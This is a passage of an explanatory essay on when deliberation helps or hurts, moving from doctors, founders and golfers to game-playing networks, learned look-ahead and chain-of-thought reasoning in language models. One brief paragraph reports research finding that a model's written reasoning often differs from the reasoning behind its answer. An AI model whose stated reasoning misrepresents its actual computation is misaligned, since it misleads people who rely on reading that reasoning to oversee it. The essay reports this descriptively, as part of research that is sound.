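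Outside an experiment, a doctor also has to notice which cases need a second look. In a 2015 study by Sandra Monteiro and colleagues, residents diagnosed cases quickly and could then return to any of them. They were more likely to return to the ones they had got wrong, which shows some awareness of their errors, but they changed only 8% of their wrong diagnoses. About half of all the diagnoses were wrong, so even if every change had been correct, accuracy would have risen by only about 4 percentage points.

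Written cases also give doctors all the information they need, whereas in a clinic they have to decide what to ask and which tests to order. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, a 2025 review, notes that research on how doctors think still takes place mainly in experiments and simulations. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one exception. Hospital doctors used a guided tool to reflect on patients who had been readmitted, changed how they planned discharges, and saw a lasting fall in 30-day readmissions. Because they were reflecting on past patients, this is evidence for learning from cases, not for pausing over a diagnosis.

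### Teaching founders to test a theory

Researchers have followed start-up founders for longer and measured how their businesses fared. In 2020, Arnaldo Camuffo and three colleagues reported a randomised trial with 116 Italian start-ups. Founders in both groups attended ten training sessions on how to get feedback from the market and judge whether their idea was feasible. One group also learned to work like scientists, which meant stating a theory of why their business would succeed, deriving hypotheses from it, deciding in advance what result would count against each one, and then testing them. The other founders judged their ideas in their own way.

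A founder who wants to sell a meal-planning app might have the theory that parents find it stressful to decide what to cook, that existing recipe sites don't relieve the stress, and that parents would pay £5 a month for something that did. Any one of these could be wrong on its own. The founder might decide to go on only if at least 10 of 50 parents sign up for a paid trial. If only 4 do, the theory has failed the test. A founder who hadn't set a threshold could see 4 sign-ups as an encouraging start. If interviews show that parents worry about the cost of food rather than choosing meals, the founder knows to change the first part of the theory.

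Over about a year, the founders who learned this method earned more revenue and were more likely to pivot to a substantially different idea. They were no more likely to give up in the early stages. Camuffo and colleagues argue that the method makes founders' judgements more precise, so they pursue fewer bad ideas that look good and reject fewer good ideas that look bad.

A larger study in 2024 combined four trials in Milan, Turin and London, with 759 firms. These include the original 116, so the study is only partly a replication. Trained founders were more likely to abandon their idea. They also tended to pivot once or a few times, while founders in the control groups were more likely to pivot repeatedly or not at all. This pattern would make sense if a theory helps a founder see both that something is wrong and what to try next. Trained firms again earned more on average, but start-up revenue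 is so uneven that a few successful companies can strongly affect the average.

The small trial could easily have missed the effect on abandonment. Suppose 40% of trained founders and 30% of the others give up, a difference of 10 percentage points. With 58 firms in each group, chance alone typically shifts the measured difference by about 9 points, nearly as much as the effect. With 380 in each group, chance shifts it by about 3.4 points, so a 10-point effect would usually be detectable.

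Abandoning an idea is harder to judge as a success. It saves money and time if the idea was bad, but nobody can observe what the abandoned company would have earned. Camuffo and colleagues also suggest that the training made founders more aware of possibilities they hadn't thought of. That is good for overconfident founders, but it could also put founders off risky ideas that deserved a chance.

Many of the founders were at an early stage and had little experience of starting a company, so the trials are weaker evidence about experts than the fire and medical studies are. They are good evidence about a setting where feedback is too noisy and rare to train intuition. Founders get clearer feedback from a test of one assumption than from the success or failure of the whole company.

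### When attention gets in the way

Deliberation can also do harm, most clearly in skilled movement. In 2002, the psychologist Sian Beilock and colleagues asked experienced golfers to putt while either listening for a particular tone or attending to their swing and saying "stop" the moment it ended. The golfers putted less accurately when they attended to their swing, even though listening for the tone was also a distraction.

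In a second experiment, footballers dribbled a ball through a slalom course. Experienced players were slower with their stronger foot when they had to keep track of which side of the foot had touched the ball. They did better with their weaker foot when they paid this kind of attention, as did novices with either foot. The same instruction could therefore help or hurt the same player, depending on how well they had learned the movement.

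Thinking about technique beforehand can also hurt performance. Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson (2008) had 80 golfers putt until they holed three in a row. Half then spent five minutes describing in detail how they had putted, while the others did an unrelated verbal task. When they all repeated the putting task, the more skilled golfers who had described their technique needed about twice as many attempts as those who hadn't. Describing it hardly affected the less skilled golfers.

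A common explanation is that practice joins the parts of a movement into a single unit that runs without conscious control. Attending to one part breaks up the unit, and the player has to control each part separately, as a beginner does. For the golfers who described their putting, another possibility is that their descriptions captured the movement poorly and then interfered with their nonverbal memory of it.

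Barbara Gail Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, disputes the wider conclusion that experts perform best when they don't think. In *Thought in Action* (2016), she argues that experts often plan, monitor and adjust their actions as they perform, and that this usually helps or at least does no harm. She objects that the experiments make people attend to things no expert would choose to think about. A footballer doesn't need to know which side of the foot last touched the ball, and reporting it is an unfamiliar task. Laboratory putting also has little at stake, so participants may not try as hard as in a tournament, where they might have more reason to think.

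The objection limits what the experiments show but doesn't account for their results. Listening for tones was also an odd task, yet it hurt performance less. Montero's own case relies heavily on performers' reports of their thoughts, and experts can be wrong about how they do things. But she is right that attending to one's movements is only one kind of thinking. A golfer who studies the slope and imagines how the ball will roll is planning explicitly, and neither experiment tested whether that makes a putt worse.

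### What separates useful deliberation from the rest

The arithmetic for doctors also applies to golfers. Describing a skilled putting stroke for five minutes could correct few faults and could spoil much that already works. A resident with a misleading case is in the opposite position, because the first answer is probably wrong and the knowledge to correct it is available. The founders' first answers were also often wrong, but they couldn't correct them by thinking alone, so they were trained to get the missing knowledge from customers.

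Useful deliberation also gave people something definite to compare their first idea with. Reflecting doctors compared a diagnosis with the findings it failed to explain, and founders compared a prediction with a result. Norman's residents were only told to be careful, which gave them no new reason to doubt an answer they already believed. The decision controls look more like the successful methods, because a commander who has said what should happen next can notice when it doesn't. That is a reason to expect better decisions from them, but of these experiments, only the founder trials tracked the real-world results of people's choices.

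In all of these studies, someone else decided when the expert should deliberate. An expert working alone has to choose when to do it, and some jobs make that easier than others. A golfer can plan while standing behind the ball and then stop thinking about the swing, and a doctor can often return to a case later. A fire commander may have only seconds before giving an order, which is enough time to answer three short questions but not to write out a table of alternatives.

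## How search is turned into trained judgement

A fire commander with only seconds to decide can still benefit from planning they did earlier, if they now recognise its conclusion. Computer scientists call this amortisation, which means training a fast system to give the answers a slow search would reach. Researchers can use game programs to measure how much search the training replaces and how much playing strength is lost.

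### From calculation to recognition in people

A chess player who meets the smothered mate for the first time has to calculate it, because the queen sacrifice looks like a blunder. After solving many such positions, the player recognises the mate from where the king, queen and knight stand.

Suppose the calculation takes five minutes, and a player spends ten hours learning to recognise the pattern. The study saves as much time as it took once the pattern has come up 120 times. It may be worthwhile sooner, because five minutes on the clock during a game matter more than five minutes at home. Turning slow conclusions into fast ones is one aim of deliberate practice, in which a learner works on particular weaknesses and gets feedback.

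The medical students who reflected on cases and did better on new ones a week later may have learned this way, or they may just have remembered the diseases better. Practice can also reinforce mistakes. A player whose calculation missed a defence will later misjudge similar positions as winning, unless feedback exposes the error.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) uses the idea that repeated deep study improves people's intuitions as an analogy for training a neural network to play the board game Hex. A search finds good moves, the network learns to imitate them, and the network's quick suggestions then guide the next search.

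### The AlphaZero training loop

DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned initially from human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only by playing against itself. According to DeepMind (2017), it then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten a champion. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used a similar self-play method for other games.

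For any position, the network produces a probability p for each legal move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The program then searches by running several hundred simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that have done well so far. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that value in the average for every move along the line.

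Averaging doesn't hide an opponent's strong reply, because the search also selects the opponent's moves by how well they work for the opponent. Once the search finds a strong reply, most later simulations go through it, and the average moves towards that reply's value.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search discovers a strong reply to A, and spends 80 of its 400 simulations on A, 300 on B and 20 on C. These shares, 20%, 75% and 5%, are the improved choice, π. The program uses π to pick its move, plays the game to the end and records the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then pulls the network's two outputs towards these targets:

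p → π and v → z.

It does this by adjusting the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where the sum runs over the legal moves a. The first part measures the error in the estimate. If v was 0.2 and the player won, it is 0.64. The second part measures how badly the network's proposals match the search. In the example it is 1.12, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the network proposed exactly 20%, 75% and 5%.

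After many such adjustments, the network tends to propose moves like B without any search. The next search starts from better proposals, so the same 400 simulations reach further along the lines that matter and produce better targets. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that the loop needs both parts because a search finds a strong move for one position but its result doesn't carry over to others, while a network can generalise across positions.

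The network learns from the rules and final results of games as well as from its own estimates. Near the end of a game, the search reaches positions where one side has won, and these correct the network's estimates. Searches from slightly earlier positions then use the corrected estimates, so accuracy spreads back towards the opening. Training can still stall if the network gives a good move such a low probability that the search hardly visits it. AlphaZero's developers therefore added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search.

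### The same network with and without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a chess tournament that shows how much playing strength comes from search. It included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Each played in three ways: choosing the move to which its network gave the highest probability, choosing the move that led to the position its network rated highest, and searching with 400 simulations.

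| Program | Strongest proposal (Elo) | Best position one move ahead (Elo) | 400 simulations (Elo) | Puzzles solved, strongest proposal / 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 | 56.1% / 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 | 88.6% / 99.6% |

By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's strongest proposals would score about 2 points in 100 games against AlphaZero with search, and Leela's would score about 4 against Leela with search. The middle column already includes some look-ahead, because the program examines the position after each legal move.

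Leela's network, looking just one move ahead, came within about 50 rating points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Better training had made up for nearly all of that search. But Leela also gained 440 points when it searched, so search still helped a stronger network. The ratings come from games between programs and don't correspond to human ratings.

### Chess without search at the board

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know whether training could replace search entirely. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move and produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing. The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict these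 estimates. To choose a move, the program predicts the estimate for each legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction.

The largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.3% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data, so memory for whole positions can't explain the result. In the tournament, however, it was rated 2299, while Stockfish, the engine it had learned from, reached 2711 with the same 50 milliseconds for each legal move. At those ratings, the transformer would score about 9 points in 100 games against Stockfish.

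The gap between the transformer's ratings of 2895 against people and 2299 against programs has several possible causes. People often resign lost positions, while programs play on and may escape defeat. Programs may also punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings are hard to compare.

Some of the transformer's weaknesses come from the way it learned. It receives only the current position, so it can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. The researchers added a check for moves that would cause this immediately, but the program still can't plan to avoid being forced into it. The training labels also gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so in winning positions the transformer could switch between plans without finishing the game. When it rated its five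 best moves all above 99% to win, the researchers had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them, which means the program's play was not entirely free of search.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the evidence doesn't justify calling such networks "grandmaster" and prefer "master". Nobody has tested the networks at classical time limits, where human opponents would have hours to look for the networks' mistakes.

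Later networks need much less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter transformer on games Leela played against itself while searching 600 positions per move. When the transformer played the move it proposed most strongly, it reached a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for the earlier transformer on the same scale, and used less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. When it instead chose moves by evaluating the position after each legal move, it reached 2466.

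The same network made the full Leela engine more than 100 Elo points stronger, and versions of Leela with Chessformer networks won several computer tournaments ahead of Stockfish. So a good chess network still plays best with search. In Go, KataGo also needed search to become superhuman in 2022.

Average ratings don't show where networks without search fall short. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Chessformer network on positions with a forced checkmate. They counted a position as solved only if every move the network chose kept the forced mate.

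| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without search | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The network solves longer mates less often partly because they give it more chances to go wrong, but also because the first move itself seems to become harder to find. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. Dividing the network's success rate on mates in five (58.0%) by its rate on mates in four (77.2%) therefore suggests that it finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time. The same calculation gives 83% for a mate in four and 94% for a mate in three. These estimates are rough because the puzzles at each length differ.

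### Exchanging training for thinking time

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training compute it takes to replace test-time compute, which is the computation a program spends choosing a move. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute let a program reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute.

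Suppose a program took 100 million units of computation to train and uses 450 units per move. The table applies Jones's exchange rate twice. The last column is the extra training computation divided by the computation it saves on each move.

| Training | Test-time compute per move | Moves before the extra training pays off |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million units | 450 units | – |
| 1 billion units | 30 units | 2.1 million |
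| 10 billion units | 2 units | 321 million |

Someone who wants to win a single match should search for longer rather than add training, but a company whose program plays millions of games should train more, up to a point. The second increase in training takes ten times as much compute as the first and saves only 28 units per move, because little search is left to remove.

Jones was surprised that the trade-off between training and search favoured training so much, because a search has to improve only one decision while training has to improve the network across all positions. The trade-off may be specific to small versions of Hex, since Brown's estimate for poker was far more favourable to search. Harder games also need more training. In Jones's experiments, each step up in board size multiplied the training needed for perfect play by seven.

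All of Jones's networks learned from games played with search. His result therefore shows that search during training can substitute for search during play, but not that a program could have learned as much without any search.

### Look-ahead inside a network

"Without search" means that the program running the network doesn't search. The network itself passes each position through a series of layers, and it might compute some consequences of moves in those layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied one of Leela's networks, which has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal values, or activations, for each square of the board.

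"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the rook doesn't reach h4 until the third move.

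To test this, the researchers made a small change to each board that affected which move was best. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced its activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed board. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the largest reduction from any other square averaged only 0.55.

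The researchers also found a component that often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Setting a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million numbers of that type in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a simple classifier to read the third move's destination from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

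Jenner and colleagues stress that they selected positions where look-ahead was likely and tested only one line of play in each. They didn't show that the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other. The results varied greatly with the type of position, for example whether the opponent's reply was a capture on the same square.

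Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move the same network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the solution but the final output didn't. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, but its last layers had shifted towards safer moves, and 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When they altered the activations to make safety count for less, the network solved 72% of the puzzles.

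In 97% of these cases, the network rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose, so explicitly comparing the two would have corrected the choice. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that Leela uses to produce its training targets. On average, it put 93% of its visits on the correct move, so the network had failed to learn a choice that this search would have trained it to make.

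### A network that learned to plan in Sokoban

The evidence for planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a network that learns to solve these puzzles from rewards alone. Its designers gave it no search procedure or explicit model of what each action does, but let it repeat its internal computation several times before each step.

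In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They could predict from their network's activations for each square whether it would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network first planned a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

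To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the first step along the long one. Doing this in the final layer made the network take the long route in 99% of levels, compared with 28% for random alterations of similar size. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the figures were 81% and 4%.

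The network also made more accurate plans when the researchers gave it extra time to compute by making it stand still for five steps at the start. During training, this benefit appeared at about the same time as the plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar network's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. That network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

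Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Learned connections extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can form.

### Telling look-ahead from stored patterns

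Reading a future move from a network's activations doesn't prove that the network worked it out. A player who recognises the smothered mate knows how it ends without calculating it again, and a network might likewise store the third move as part of a familiar pattern. Jenner and colleagues' interventions show that the information affects the network's choice, which the classifier alone couldn't show, but a stored sequence could also affect it.

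Unfamiliar cases are a better test, because stored patterns should fail when familiar pieces combine in ways the training never covered, while a procedure that works out consequences should still apply. The Sokoban network learned on 10×10 grids, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40×40 level by strengthening the connections that extend its routes. Bush and colleagues also saw sensible plans in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared or vanished during play. These results, together with the benefit from extra time, make it unlikely that the network relies only on stored patterns.

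The chess evidence is more mixed. Cruz found that the network seemed to handle the third, fifth and seventh moves by similar means, as a general procedure would. But its dependence on the type of position suggests a collection of specialised routines. Both explanations predict the drop in accuracy on longer mates. A general procedure could compute only so many steps in a network with 15 layers, and specialised routines would have fewer long patterns to learn from in training.

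The Sokoban network therefore fits the definition of explicit planning fairly well, because it represents future states and changes its route when that route won't reach the target. The chess network represents future moves in some tactical positions, but there is less evidence that it compares possible futures. Neither network had a search procedure when choosing actions, so a lack of visible search is poor evidence that a system isn't planning.

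### What the training still has to supply

Amortisation can remove most of the search needed when choosing a move. This weakens play somewhat in chess, but perhaps very little in other games. In backgammon, where dice make long lines of play hard to predict, *PureTD* (2026) describes a network that plays without look-ahead and beats two established programs even when they look one move ahead.

That network also learned without the deep search that AlphaZero uses in training, and the Sokoban network learned from rewards alone, so training doesn't always require search. In chess, though, the strongest networks that play without search have all learned from engines that do search. Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the Chessformer network by letting it play against itself without search. The share of mates in four it solved rose from 77% to 81%, but it gained only about 17 Elo points, and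 some of that gain may be luck because they had tried many settings. They started from a network that had already learned from search, so the experiment doesn't show how strong a network trained from scratch by self-play without search could become.

The training also has to cover the situations the network will meet. Leela's training games are played with search. A network playing without search makes different mistakes and reaches positions that those games seldom contain. Training on only one kind of example can make this worse. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network on puzzles alone, it solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, up from 93.9%, but lost 258 Elo points in ordinary games. Every puzzle has a winning move to find, unlike most positions in ordinary games.

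Search during play can make up for some gaps in training, because it examines the current position even if training included nothing like it. Given enough search, Leela solved the puzzles in which its network had overridden the right move. But KataGo's losses to the ring attack show that search doesn't fill every gap.

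## What written reasoning adds to language models

The search in a game program is usually a separate procedure, so researchers can switch it off and see how well the network plays alone. Most language models have no separate search procedure. Their nearest equivalent is written reasoning, or chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers can prevent it by telling the model to answer immediately, and many recent models have a setting that turns it on or off.

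### One pass through the network

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through its layers once, from first to last, in what is called a forward pass. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can take in a single pass. A longer question lets the model do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't add sequential steps.

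Suppose a puzzle starts with the number 7 and applies 100 rules in turn, such as "double the number if it is below 50, otherwise subtract 37". Each result depends on the one before. If each layer of a 60-layer network could apply one rule, a single pass could apply at most 60. A model that writes down each result can read it back in the next pass and apply just one more rule. Writing 100 results takes at least 100 passes, so the computation can run through 6,000 layers in sequence instead of 60.

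Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much sequential computation a model can do without putting any of it into words. The measure, from a 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is the length of the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as written tokens. In the puzzle, writing extends the computation to 6,000 layers, but the longest unreadable stretch is still 60. People can therefore follow a long computation at many points, if the text reflects what the model computed.

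### How far the comparison with human thought goes

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares written reasoning to a notebook, which saves a person from holding every step in short-term memory. In its tests, which used trick questions like the bat-and-ball puzzle, ChatGPT models avoided more of the traps when they wrote out their reasoning, but they still solved most of the questions when the researchers demanded the shortest possible answer. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats intuition as an immediate answer or a short chain of thought, and deliberation as a long one.

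A language model's immediate answer resembles an expert's intuition in some respects, and its written reasoning resembles explicit planning. The immediate answer depends on training and gets the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard, while writing adds further steps and a kind of working memory. But a single pass can include some calculation and even some look-ahead, as it does in the chess and Sokoban networks, so an immediate answer doesn't always come from recognition.

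The reasoning a model writes also often differs from the reasoning that produced its answer, as research cited in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) shows.

The length of a model's written reasoning also does not show how hard the model finds a problem. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on sentences that people find hard to process, including comparative illusions such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine but makes no sense. The model wrote more about these than about ordinary sentences, as expected if it finds the same things hard. But it often wrote about 1,000 tokens on the ordinary sentences too, and sometimes about 3,000.

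Even when the text leads to the answer, it may not be planning. A model asked to move a meeting might calculate that 14:30 plus 45 minutes is 15:15, check the calendar again to confirm that the room is free, or explain its choice to the user. It plans explicitly only if it works out the consequences of a change, such as a later start making a colleague miss a train, and uses them to choose a time.

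### Which tasks benefit

Early results suggested that written reasoning mainly helped with calculation. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) combined published comparisons with new tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Writing out steps improved accuracy substantially in mathematics and logic, and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, immediate answers were almost as accurate as reasoned ones unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

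Sprague and colleagues found that much of the benefit of written reasoning came from carrying out symbolic steps more accurately, and that a program built to solve such problems was more accurate still. But when they ran their tests, researchers mostly got models to reason in writing by asking them to. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason before answering.

*Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compared nine models, some of which had this training. The tasks, all of which could benefit from step-by-step work, included mathematics, scheduling, navigation and problems in which the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Scheduling and navigation are closer to planning than most exam questions are, but they still have definite rules and answers that a program can check.

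### Tasks on which reasoning hurts

Also in 2024, Liu and colleagues started from tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they think in words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes three on which written reasoning made models do worse too: judging whether new strings of symbols followed the same hidden rules as earlier ones, recognising a face among several that would fit similar descriptions, and learning a category that had exceptions.

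*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people generally do well on the task with hidden rules until someone asks them to put their reasoning into words. The golfers who putted worse after describing their technique may have had a similar problem. A model that writes down an oversimplified rule has an additional problem, because it reads that rule on every later pass and can build on it. People and models may still fail for different reasons, since models don't have the same limits on memory and attention as people.

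More recent studies turn reasoning on and off in the same model, so differences in training can't explain the results. *SyntaxBench* (2026) did this on tasks about the characters in a piece of text, such as recognising palindromes. After four worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B was right 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it. The drop wasn't due to answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Fewer than 5% of the immediate answers were wrong, so reasoning had few errors to correct, and it must have changed at least about 7% of the right answers to wrong ones. Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way.

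Reasoning can also fail to correct a mistake. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how sources influence the judgements of three Claude models and Qwen3 32B. Spurious numbers influenced the models about as much as a plausible method did, whether reasoning was on or off. These models resemble the residents who were told to be careful but had no new reason to doubt their first diagnosis.

Results on commonsense questions are mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped with questions about social intentions, where the literal reading is misleading. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics or about which part of a sentence a word applies to, because it sometimes replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one.

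*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people know or believe. As with the slow moves of chess professionals, harder questions could explain both the length and the failures. But limiting the number of tokens reduced the problem, which is better evidence that some of the extra reasoning did harm. The models also tended to start from one of the offered answers and look for a way to justify it. They chose wrong options less often when the researchers made them work out an answer before matching it to an option.

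### Why a longer chain can be worse

Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but also creates more opportunities for error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves a problem in n steps and that each step fails with probability

0.01 + 1/n².

The 0.01 stands for slips that can happen at any step, and 1/n² for the difficulty of the step, which falls as the steps get smaller. If one error spoils the answer, the chance of getting it right is

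(0.99 − 1/n²)ⁿ.

The chance of success is 55% with two steps, 82% with ten and 65% with forty. A more capable model might fail each of n steps with probability 0.01 + 0.25/n². It would do best with only five steps, where its chance of success is 90%.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning got longer, and the best length was shorter for more capable models. Wu and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors, while *The Deterministic Horizon* attributes it to the model's limited capacity to attend to earlier text. Both causes can contribute, since a model that loses track of its earlier results will make more errors at each step.

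The calculation assumes that the model never corrects an error. Reasoning models often go back and revise, so a longer chain can also fix a wrong answer. But they can revise too readily. In research by Wang and colleagues that the same paper cites, models working on hard problems used more than three times as many tokens in wrong answers as in right ones and switched approaches about five times as often. Again, the hardest problems may have caused some of these differences.

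*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models also put effort into reasoning when it can't be worthwhile. On trivial problems, some wrote tens or hundreds of times as much as models without reasoning, for a marginal gain. Some were given a correct answer but set it aside and kept reasoning. Judged by the value of computation, these models continue long after the benefit of further reasoning stops justifying the computation it requires.

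### What models can do without writing

Researchers can compare immediate answers with longer work by measuring how long the same problems take people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, calls its measure the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the time human experts need for tasks that a model is expected to complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may take far less than two hours to do a task that takes experts two hours.

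In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, Greenblatt (2025) applied the same method to fairly easy mathematics problems that models had to answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling every nine months. Greenblatt also reports that repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improves immediate answers, although it adds no written reasoning. The repetition lets the network do more computation in parallel.

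When models can reason in writing, use tools and act over many steps, their horizons are much longer. In 2025, METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 on mostly software tasks that a program can mark. By May 2026, METR was warning that those tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, and the update found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

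Comparing 3.5 minutes with more than two hours would exaggerate what writing contributes. The models and the tasks differ, and METR's agents have tools as well as written reasoning. METR timed skilled professionals on most of its tasks, while Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical participant in a US mathematics competition. The time scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 on METR's software tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

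Growth rates are safer to compare than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, while systematic errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A horizon that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5 times a year, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. If both trends are roughly right, models are quickly getting better at answering at once, but they are improving much faster at working through a long task.

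### Planning a rhyme

A model can also prepare for a later word without writing the plan down. In 2025 Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a verse whose first line ends in "grab it". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that words rhyming with "grab it" were already active inside the model at the line break, before it wrote the second line. The model then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". Without such preparation, a model could easily reach the end of the line with no rhyming word that fits the sentence.

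That study examined one model in detail with a complex method. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed simpler tests that work on many models. They used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activations as it runs. The published abstract reports that, across models, steering could change which rhyme a model produced, such as one ending in "-ight", or which answer it gave to a question, such as "whale".

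Like the experiments on Leela's chess network, these interventions show that the model uses information about what comes later. It represents a future word and chooses earlier words to suit it, which fits part of the definition of explicit planning. But the aim is only a rhyme or an answer a few words away, and the results don't show that the model imagines several lines and compares their outcomes.

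### Long tasks and real work

METR's tasks are much longer than a line of verse, but a long task doesn't necessarily require a long plan. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools and sees the results, can make progress by trying one repair, running the program and reacting to what happens. The commander at the plastics factory worked similarly when he watched for the smoke to change colour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

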